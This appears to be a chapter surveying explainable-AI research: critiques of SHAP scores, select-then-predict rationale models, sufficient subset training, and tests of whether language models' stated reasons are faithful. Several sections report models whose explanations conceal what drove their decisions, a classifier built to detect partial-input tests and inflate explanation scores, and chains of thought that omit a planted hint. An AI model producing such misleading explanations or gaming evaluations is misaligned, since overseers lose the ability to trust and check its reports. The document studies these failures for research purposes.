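Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal robustly sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value and that a relevant one can have a Shapley value of zero. They argue that the Shapley values are wrong in these cases.

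Ben's application illustrates the first problem. SHAP assigns each set of features the model's average output when we hold those features fixed and vary the others. If all forms are equally likely, the model approves 5/8 of them. Ben's missing guarantor then scores −5/12, his low income −7/24 and his clean record +1/12, which together take the average from 5/8 down to 0. His record is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense, since he would have been refused with any record. It still gets a positive score because a clean record helps on some forms whose other entries differ from his.

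*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A model has two yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if the first feature is "yes". If the first is "no", it returns 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when the second is "no". When both features are "yes", the output is 1, and the first feature alone guarantees this. But the average output over all four possible inputs is 0.75, and it is 1.25 when we fix only the second feature to "yes". Fixing the first feature to "yes" therefore adds 0.25 if we do it first, and subtracts 0.25 if we do it second. These changes cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is zero, while the second feature's is 0.25.

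*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs. The SHAP software adds a separate problem because it only estimates the values. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs and found that it ordered every pair of features correctly for only 3.5% of them.

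*Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query, accepts the criticism that SHAP breaks a very natural rule about irrelevant items, and suggests other scores derived from Shapley values. A common defence is that SHAP works in practice. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that cites SHAP's role in discoveries reported in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour. That is a fair answer to the citations but not to the discoveries, which would be some evidence for SHAP if other methods confirmed them. Even then, a discovery about the world doesn't show that the scores correctly explain one output.

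A better defence is that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets measure different things. Camburu and colleagues, writing before the dispute began, consider both correct. They say that Shapley values measure a feature's average importance across many altered versions of an input, while a minimal sufficient subset identifies the features that matter for the input as it stands. Lundberg and Lee had asked people to divide a payment among three workers who scored 5, 4 and 0, when the payment depended only on the highest score. According to Camburu and colleagues, everyone gave the workers 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. The only minimal sufficient subset is the top scorer. But Lundberg and Lee didn't report how many people took part or what instructions they received.

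Huang and Marques-Silva's argument depends on defining an unimportant feature as one that belongs to no minimal sufficient subset, which is the point in dispute. Ben's clean record is important in another sense, because it is the reason a high income would be enough to get him the loan. His subset leaves this out, while the score of +1/12 is at least a hint of it. Ben would still be wrong to conclude that his record affected this refusal. The SHAP score of zero in the two-feature example is harder to defend, because most people would take it to mean that the first feature had no effect, yet changing that feature alone changes the output from 1 to 1.5. Huang and Marques-Silva have therefore shown that the usual way of reading SHAP scores is unsafe, but not that the scores measure nothing.

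Létoffé and colleagues offer a corrected score. It is still a Shapley value, but a set of features now counts as 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Ben's income and missing guarantor each get 1/2, and his record gets 0. The correction removes both problems by definition, but it also removes the hint about Ben's record.

They compared the rankings from the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Average overlap ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of irises. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the irises. Low overlap also can't show which ranking is better, since each is correct by its own definition.

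Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend agreement between explanation methods as a sign of trustworthiness, but warn that the methods may all be wrong together. They therefore want each method to give consistent results across related cases before anyone compares it with others. Agreement is most convincing when the methods are prone to different errors. A subset tested on a black background and Shapley values calculated with the same background share a source of error, so it would be better to repeat one of the tests with realistic replacements.

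## Models trained to select their own subset

An ordinary model handles masked inputs poorly, partly because it was never trained on them. One way to avoid this problem is to build a model that always works from a subset of its input. For example, it might pick a few words from a film review and classify the review from those words alone. The model returns a sufficient subset with its answer, so nobody has to search for one.

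### Select, then predict

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early model of this kind from two neural networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words. A predictor receives only the marked words, called the rationale, and returns a class. Lei and colleagues wanted rationales to be short, coherent and sufficient for the same prediction. The training data contain the correct classes but no examples of good rationales.

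The two networks learn together. Write z_t = 1 if the selector marks word t and z_t = 0 if it doesn't. For a text of n words, training reduces the predictor's error plus a penalty, which *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) gives as

λ₁ max(0, |z|/n − d) + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}| / (n − 1)

The λ₁ term applies only if the selector marks more than a fraction d of the words. The λ₂ term counts how often the marking starts or stops, so it favours whole phrases over scattered words.

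Researchers often call these rationales faithful by construction, arguing that words the predictor never received can't have influenced it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still makes this argument, concluding that the selected words must have been responsible for the classification. The predictor does receive only the selected words, but the selector reads the whole input, so the other words can still affect the classification by influencing which words are selected.

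### Selections that carry the answer

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple counterexample. An ordinary classifier that nobody can interpret uses the whole review to label it "positive" or "negative". A selector then passes on the first word of the review if the label is "positive", and the first two words if it is "negative". The predictor only has to count the words to recover the label. The combined model is as accurate as the original classifier, but its rationales do not explain its answers.

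The same trick works on the loan model. Suppose a selector applies the lender's rule to the whole form, then passes the predictor only the applicant's age if the answer is "approve" and only the repayment record if it is "refuse". The predictor approves when it receives an age and refuses when it receives a record. Every applicant gets the correct decision, but the explanation for Ana's approval is her age, and the explanation for Ben's refusal is his clean repayment record.

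A reader would soon notice rationales like these, so Zheng and colleagues describe a version that is harder to spot. Its selector passes on the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's prediction. These rationales look sensible, but the decision still happens inside the hidden classifier. A single network could learn to imitate the classifier and the selector together, which would leave no separate classifier to find.

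Training can even favour such codes. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, consider inputs that fully determine the class and have at least as many features as there are classes. They prove that if training penalises every extra feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input, because the choice of feature can identify the class. In their experiments, a method called L2X selected one pixel from each picture of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96% of the time, even though a single pixel's brightness isn't enough to distinguish ten digits.

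In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked for codes in trained text models. They removed the words, kept only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, and trained another network to predict the model's decision from that pattern. In a second test, they used only the rationale's length and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. The table shows how often the predictions were correct for models of Lei and colleagues' design.

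| Texts | Random guess | Selection pattern alone | Length, capitals and punctuation in the full text | The same counts in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50% | 69.1% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 25% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50% | 60.8% | 56.4% | 60.4% |

The patterns clearly carry information about the decisions, but as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this doesn't prove that the predictors use it. A selector that chose words only for their content could produce the same patterns if, say, people who like a film tend to put their verdict at the end. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. On AG News, the counts from the full article did as well as the selection pattern, and the pattern shows how long the article is. The IMDB result is harder to dismiss this way. To find out what a predictor uses, we would have to intervene,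 for example by keeping the pattern and swapping the words.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a network can be highly accurate while its explanations omit the inputs it used. The paper studies graph networks, which classify sets of connected nodes such as molecules. In one task, the class depends on whether a graph has more red nodes or more blue ones. Every graph also contains one irrelevant green node and one irrelevant violet node. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the green node for one class and only the violet node for the other. The model then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations contain none of the red or blue nodes that determine the class.

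Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained three kinds of graph network to do this on four tasks, using background pixels as the code for digits and punctuation marks for film reviews. Accuracy never fell more than about two percentage points below that of normal training. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations scored at least 92 out of 100 for matching the planted ones. Someone could use this method to hide a model's reliance on race or sex. Azzolin and colleagues also report that such explanations can emerge without manipulation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) suggests that this happens because training implicitly favours minimal subgraphs, such as the green node, from which the classifier gives the intended output.

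### The dominant selector

A rationale can also mislead without containing a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that wrongly classifies the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative. The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews, even more strongly than "disappointed" does. But its training also rewarded it for choosing words that people would choose, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it sends "disappointed" to the classifier instead.

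"Disappointed" is generally weak evidence of a negative review, since reviewers also write "not disappointed". But this selector passes the word on only after classifying the review as negative, so in the rationales the predictor receives, it is strong evidence of one. A developer would conclude that the model puts too much weight on "disappointed" and would try to fix the wrong fault.

We can expose this by testing the whole model instead of the predictor alone. If we keep "disappointed" and change "Iran" to "Hawaii", the output becomes positive. So "disappointed" is sufficient for the predictor but not robustly sufficient for the model. Masking the other words wouldn't expose this, because the selector would then have only "disappointed" to select and the output would stay negative.

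How such a test changes the unselected part can affect how many planted explanations it rejects. One existing test replaces the unselected part of a graph with the corresponding part of another graph. Azzolin and colleagues found that it rejected at most 3% of the planted explanations on the red and blue task, while their own test, which allows every kind of change to the unselected part, rejected about half. On the digit task, both tests rejected nearly all of them.

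### Deciding before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to reverse the order, which they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector looks for words that support this class.
3. The predictor runs again on those words alone, to verify that it returns the same class.

The selector can no longer influence the decision, and the model loses no accuracy, because it still classifies the full text. Select-then-predict models, by contrast, made more errors than comparable full-text models in nearly every comparison Jacovi and Goldberg collected, in one case about three times as many.

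They also argue that predict-select-verify fits one of the two ways people naturally read highlighted words. A reader may take the words as a summary made before a decision, or as evidence gathered to support one. Select-then-predict guarantees neither, because the selector may have determined the prediction before it selected the words. In predict-select-verify, the words serve as evidence, and the last step checks that they are enough to support the prediction.

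But this is no longer a new kind of explanation, because words that preserve the class when everything else is masked are a baseline sufficient subset. Zheng and colleagues object that masking can distort the result, which Jacovi and Goldberg partly address by including randomly masked texts in training. Their guarantee also doesn't rule out a misleading choice. If "disappointed" alone is enough for "negative", the selector can report it and leave out "Iran".

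To get more informative subsets, they let the user name a foil. In one example, a model put a business article about a flaw in Siemens phones under science and technology. Without the headline, the model would have chosen business. Adding one word from the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" or "Users") was enough to change the answer back to science and technology. A developer can see from this where to look for the mistake, but might not from a list of words sufficient for "science and technology".

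### A separately trained evaluator

Jethani and colleagues keep the original order but prevent the two networks from developing a shared code. Their evaluator, EVAL-X, learns to predict the class from random subsets in which each feature has a 50% chance of appearing. Because the selection is random, it contains no information about the class, and the evaluator has to learn from the features' values. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

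They then used the same idea to train an explainer called REAL-X. Its predictor also learns from random subsets, and its selector learns to choose features that help this predictor. On the digits, REAL-X's own predictor was right 93.8% of the time, and the separate evaluator was right 86.7% of the time. For two other methods that train both networks together, the evaluator's accuracy was 50% and 57%.

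REAL-X was also better at selecting features that determine which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for heart damage might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A jointly trained selector can use the blood test to choose the relevant image, then pass on only that image, leaving the blood test out of the explanation. In three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, REAL-X selected it every time, while the other methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

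Two radiologists then compared the four methods on 50 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, they ranked the regions each method selected by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. But the radiologists were judging what would be enough for a radiologist, so they would rank a faithful explanation last if the network relied on something like the rulers in the skin cancer photographs. The ranking is still some evidence about REAL-X in particular, because its predictor received only the selected regions and hadn't learned to read a code from the selector's choices.

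Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found an easy way to get a high score from EVAL-X. They explained each of a film-review classifier's predictions by picking the words in the review most typical of the predicted class in the training data, without looking at how the classifier had used the review. Given ten such words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, and given 100 it roughly matched the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%.

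Hsia and colleagues regard this as a code that EVAL-X failed to detect. It might be fairer to say that EVAL-X measures something else, namely how well the selected words support the class. Words typical of negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative, so they deserve a good score. But this method would have picked the same words whatever the classifier had relied on, so the score does not show that the model used them.

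### A definition of encoding

These papers use "encoding" somewhat loosely. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define it by comparing two probabilities. Let v be the selected features, a their values, and y the class. An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with positive probability,

P(y | x_v = a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

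We can learn something about the class from the selector's choice that we can't learn from the selected values alone. Take the selector that picks Ben's clean record. If all forms are equally likely, the lender refuses a quarter of applicants with a clean record. But it refuses every applicant whose clean record this selector picks, so the choice of feature reveals the lender's decision.

Under this definition, if a subset guarantees the model's output on every possible form, that output has a probability of 1 on both sides, and the selector's choice can't add any information. "Low income and no guarantor" therefore can't be a code for refusal, however the software found it. A subset could still be a code if it is sufficient only for one baseline, for a narrow range of changes, or for the predictor alone.

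Puli and colleagues also show that REAL-X can encode when its explanations must be very short. They built images from four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label "cat" or "dog". When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the picture that supplied the label and left out the colour. If colours and animals are equally common, a dog in one of the pictures makes the label "dog" 75% likely, but knowing that the selector chose that picture makes the label certain.

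EVAL-X gave this explanation a better score than one that always showed the same animal picture, which encodes nothing. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for encoding:

score = EVAL-X score − α × (information about the class in the choice of features, given their values)

With a large enough α, any explanation method that doesn't encode ranks above any method that does. This seems too strict for a general ranking. A method that always shows the same picture doesn't encode, but that picture is irrelevant half the time, and many people would prefer to see the relevant animal even without the colour. The penalty is more useful as a sign that a method encodes. In this example, the best response is to allow a second patch so that the explanation can include the colour.

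They also applied the score to subsets chosen by Llama 3, a 2024 language model. Each review had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They told the model to select every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but not the second sentence, although that sentence determined which adjective to use.

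### Sufficient subset training

Bassan and colleagues take another approach in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, partly to avoid the hard search for small subsets in a finished model. Their method, sufficient subset training, trains one network to return both a class and a score for each feature, and selects the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the network processes each example twice. The first pass uses the full input. The second pass keeps the selected features, replaces the others, and checks whether the class stays the same. Training minimises a total of three losses:

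L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

- **Prediction loss:** L_pred is high if the first pass gives the correct class a low probability.
- **Faithfulness loss:** L_faith is high if the second pass gives a low probability to the class that the first pass chose.
- **Cardinality loss:** L_card is the sum of the feature scores, so it favours small subsets.

The replacements in the second pass depend on which of the three kinds of sufficiency the designer wants. For robust sufficiency, training searches for the small changes to the other features that disrupt the prediction most. The table shows this version's results on images. Backward selection and Anchors were applied to networks with ordinary training.

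| Images | Method | Share of image kept | Subsets that passed the robust test | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | sufficient subset training | 1.4% | 99.3% | about 0.000001 s |
| | backward selection | 2.4% | 98.1% | 4.3 s |
| | Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | sufficient subset training | 13.0% | 90.4% | about 0.00001 s |
| | backward selection | 0.9% | 84.6% | 195 s |
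| | Anchors | 20.9% | 86.5% | 0.8 s |
| ImageNet (photographs) | sufficient subset training | 0.5% | 80.9% | about 0.0001 s |
| | backward selection | 0.15% | 77.3% | 262 s |
| | Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |

Selecting subsets this way is much faster, although each training step takes at least twice the usual computation. Anchors was more reliable on ImageNet, but its subsets were much larger. The new training raised accuracy by 0.15% on MNIST but lowered it by 1.96% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet. Nearly a fifth of the ImageNet subsets failed the test, so the training encourages sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. A user could catch some of the failures by running the network once more on the altered input.

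On text, accuracy fell by less than 1%. When a fixed mask replaced the other words, the method kept 29% of the words in film reviews, and 98% of its subsets passed the matching test. Backward selection's subsets passed as often with 23% of the words. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 96% of the new method's subsets passed, compared with 49% for backward selection. However, the new method's subsets were three times as large, at 39% of the words.

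With random replacement words, the method kept about half of the text on both tasks. In an experiment on digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the method also keeps half of the input when there is almost no penalty for size. They think this is because the scores start near the 0.5 threshold and hardly move. The text selections may also partly reflect the scores' starting values.

### Whether the encoding objection applies

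In this design, the network predicts the class from the full input, so the selected subset can't carry a hidden decision to the predictor. The choice of features could still act as a code that helps the network pass the second test. The same training teaches the network to select features and to predict the class from them, so it could learn to infer the class from which features remain.

To do this, the network would have to treat altered inputs differently from ordinary ones, which is easy to arrange. Hsia and colleagues added a component to a film-review classifier that detected when the classifier was being tested on part of a review. The classifier's predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. But its scores on two standard tests of explanations rose so much that randomly chosen words scored higher than three established methods had without the added component.

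One result on MNIST looks like a code. When the other pixels were replaced with random values, the network returned the same digit for 99.1% of pictures, although the subsets contained only 0.65% of the pixels, or about five per picture. Five well-chosen pixels may sometimes identify a digit, but their brightness alone seems unlikely to do so this reliably. Bassan and colleagues measured size, sufficiency, accuracy and speed, none of which would reveal a code. We could test for one by copying the five pixels into pictures of other digits, as with the panda's bamboo.

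The subsets from the robust version are small for a different reason. Training a network against small, damaging changes makes its output more stable, and if no small change can alter the output, the empty set is sufficient. The 11 or so pixels in the first row of the table may therefore be enough because small changes to the rest of the picture do not alter the output, rather than because those pixels identify the digit.

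This also complicates the comparison with older methods, because they were applied to different networks. We would have to run backward selection and Anchors on the newly trained network as well to tell how much of the difference comes from a better explainer and how much from a network that is easier to explain.

For the same reason, sufficient subset training can't explain a refusal that Ben received from an older model. Hsia and colleagues make the same objection to tests that retrain a model before evaluating an explanation of it. The objection doesn't apply if the lender uses the new network from the start and accepts any loss of accuracy.

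### What "self-explaining" guarantees

The subset chosen by a select-then-predict model accurately shows which features its predictor received. In sufficient subset training, the network processes the whole input before it returns a class, so its subset doesn't show which features it received. The subset contains features that are supposed to have been enough for that class, and someone still has to check that they were.

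Neither design explains why the model chose those features. Zheng and colleagues think this makes a rationale no better than an unexplained prediction. They compare a rationale to the list of numbers that an image network computes just before its answer. The answer depends entirely on those numbers, but nobody regards them as an explanation. Their view seems a little too harsh, since people can read the words in a rationale and notice when it is absurd. But an absurd rationale is much stronger evidence of a problem with the model than a sensible one is that the model is sound.

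They also tested how well people can understand a selector. They replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative", and considered only cases where the prediction stayed the same. In two trained models, the selection changed in 23% and 34% of these cases. In the less stable model, most of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. This doesn't prove that the selectors were using a code, because a review can contain several sufficient subsets and a small change may favour a different one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten examples and tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. The study was small and the students had little practice, but the results give no sign that the selectors were easy to understand.

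A simpler selector would help if people could read its rule directly. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a selector that summarises the text without access to the task, so it has no verdict to pass on to the predictor, but in 2020 they knew of no model that worked this way. Without such a design, someone has to test the selector too. If the selector in a lender's model passes on only "low income" and "no guarantor", Ben knows what the predictor worked from. To find out whether his age affected the selection, someone has to change his age on the form and run both networks again.

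## Language models that state their own reasons

Suppose the lender replaces its classifier with a large language model, a network trained to continue text. The prompt contains Ben's form, and the model writes, "Refuse. The applicant has a low income, no guarantor and little financial resilience." The lender gets these reasons without searching for a subset or training a selector, but they may not match the computation that produced the refusal.

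While a selected subset can contain only features of the input, a stated reason can also include a general principle, something false, or a judgement such as "little financial resilience", which isn't an entry on Ben's form. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that such explanations are outputs like any other, with no special authority over the answers they accompany. That is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since an ordinary output can be true.

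We can sometimes test a stated reason even when it is a principle and not a feature of the scenario. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle implies that the model would go straight both times, so its second choice was inconsistent with the reason it gave for the first.

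### Testing the factors a model names

When a stated reason does name features, we can test it much as we would test a subset. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, gave each named factor two scores:

- **Necessity:** change only this factor, and count how often the output changes.
- **Sufficiency:** keep this factor, hide or remove the other changeable information, and count how often the output stays the same.

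The paper's experiments used two tasks with 100 synthetic cases each. In one, the model chose among 13 financial advisers for a client described by 18 features. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules). The model also had to name the three factors that most influenced its output, in order, from a fixed list. The paper counts eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The others are three Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

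| Average over the eight | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The order of the stated reasons contains some information, since the correlation is not zero. But the stated reasons leave out influential factors, especially when there are many to choose from. When rating prompts, the models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests had a greater effect on the rating.

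The test is harsh in some respects. It compares the best of up to 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs, so random variation favours the unnamed factors. The instructions also asked the models to consider both necessity and sufficiency but give a single ranking. In the adviser task, the measured rankings by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so no single ranking could have matched both well.

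A bigger problem is that the test measures factors one at a time. Changing any single entry on Ana's form leaves her approved, so all her entries would get a necessity score of zero, including the guarantor that was enough for approval. Neither of Ben's two facts is enough for refusal without the other, so a model that correctly named both could score badly on sufficiency. Pawar and colleagues do compare sets of factors, but by averaging the individual scores. To test Ben's explanation properly, we would have to hold both facts fixed together.

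More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the adviser task, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one it named in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% with the most reasoning. For risk ratings, the share fell from 25% to 3%. The order of the named factors didn't improve as steadily.

Unlike the lender's fixed rule, a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). If a model approves Ben after we change his income, we need to know how often it would have approved him anyway. We can find out by rerunning the original prompt, both unchanged and with a few edits that shouldn't matter. Asking for an explanation may also affect the decision, so the model could explain a decision it would not have made without the request.

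### Sufficiency when the reason is a text

A fixed list of factors makes testing easier, but people usually get explanations in ordinary sentences. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends sufficiency to any text. To test a text explanation, we look at other inputs that could have received the same explanation, rather than inputs that share a selected subset of features, and check whether the model gives them the same output.

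Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs we consider. Under the lender's rule, "no guarantor" is sufficient for refusal if every applicant has a low income, but not if some applicants have high incomes and clean records. Nguyen and colleagues prove that any explanation compatible with more than one output can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another.

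We can list every possible loan form, but not every possible prompt. Their method, called SCSuff, therefore gets the alternatives from the model itself:

1. The model answers the original input.
2. It explains the answer.
3. It uses the explanation to write other inputs that would fit it.
4. It answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the outputs with the original one.

This test is favourable to the model, because the model's own assumptions determine which inputs it is tested on. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better. A failure can mean that the explanation left something out, or that the model wrote inputs that didn't fit the explanation. Either way, someone who relied on the explanation to predict the model's answers to such inputs would often be wrong.

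A text can also be sufficient without explaining anything. "The applicant did not meet our lending criteria" is true only of applicants the lender refuses, so it guarantees refusal, but it just restates the decision. This can't happen with a subset of the entries on Ben's form, because the decision isn't one of them.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

Ben could instead ask the model what would have got him approved. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes how to check the reply. The model edits the input so that its own answer should change, then judges the edited input in a new session where it can't see the earlier conversation.

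This check shows whether an edit works, but not whether a smaller one would have worked. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) solved this with small datasets that contained every combination of a few features. One had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers ran each model on every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each answer.

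Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, usually gave changes that were much too large. All of o3's edits changed its answer, but they overshot by an average of 16% to 50% of the dataset's full range. When asked to edit a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of edits that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

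In Ben's case, the first kind of reply might be "earn £500,000 and find a guarantor", which is true but not very informative. The second might be "earn £28,000" when the cutoff is £30,000, and he could waste months acting on it. Random variation doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of its unsuccessful edits failed every time. Mayne suggests that training teaches models to predict the world but does little to encourage them to predict their own behaviour.

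In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in size went with a 12-percentage-point rise in the share of edits that changed the model's answer. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits to words people had marked as evidence.

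The 2025 study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but the two results are compatible, because its smallest open model already had 27 billion parameters and finding the smallest change that works is much harder than finding any change that works. Success on film reviews is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because replacing "terrible" with "great" would change almost any classifier's answer. The models in both studies are now far behind the best, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

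Kalyvas and colleagues also tried instructions that had the model identify the words behind its answer before editing them. The edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but they changed the answer less often, so judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would have favored the less accurate ones.

### Predicting the model from its reasons

If a stated reason describes how a model decides, it should help us predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne and colleagues (2026) had five language models predict another model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. They measured

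(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In most datasets, the paired cases differed in at most two features. For instance, a model might diagnose a patient and explain why, and the predictors would then guess its diagnosis for a similar patient of a different age. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks, although they may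 not be able to identify exactly where their answers change.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. On the income task, changing a person's race or sex did not make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their education made one about 1.4 times as likely. The models' main problem on these tasks therefore seems to be describing complicated judgements badly rather than concealing prejudice.

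A language model's explanations of its own answers may help people predict those answers less than they help other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Two language models that did a similar task improved much more, by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger.

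The participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and did harm when they contained a plausible detail that didn't determine the answer. One participant noted that the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how an explanation can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

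### Whether step-by-step reasoning causes the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it, so reasoning written before the answer can be a cause of it. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer, but it may still describe the causes correctly.

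There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning often affects its answer. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) notes that such reasoning improves accuracy on questions that take several steps, which would be hard to explain if the answer didn't depend on it. Some of the improvement could come from the extra computation rather than from what the words mean. To test whether a particular step mattered, we can intervene in Woodward's sense by editing that step, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

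Reasoning that causes an answer may still be a poor report of why the model gave it. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate a common test with the question "3! equals what?", where the options are 3 and 6 and the correct answer is 6. The researchers add a hint that the answer is 3, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. Suppose the model argues for 3 without mentioning the hint. The hint caused the argument, which may well have caused the answer, so the reader sees a real step without learning what led to it. Similarly, the reader of Jacovi and Goldberg's film review saw "disappointed" and never learned about "Iran".

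Hint tests detect only the influences that researchers think to plant, but broader tests don't show that chains of thought are especially good reports either. In Hong and Roth's study, chains of thought helped the two language models slightly less than explanations written after the answer did. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions in 2026 whether they used chains of thought or explanations written for users. Nguyen and colleagues found both kinds generally insufficient.

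On current evidence, step-by-step reasoning is often one cause of a model's answer, but it usually leaves out some of the others. The steps can also fail to explain the answer, if the model would have given the same answer whatever steps it wrote and the steps omit what did affect it.

### Whether the reasons belong to the model

The tests so far treat a stated reason as a claim about behaviour. But the reasons a loan officer gives Ben are also supposed to be considerations that the officer thought justified the decision. Philosophers disagree about whether a model can have reasons in this sense.

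In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often enough to assess a model's decision. The argument uses Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves quite well without studying its code, by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli claims only that something in our account of networks can play the role of beliefs, not that networks literally have them.

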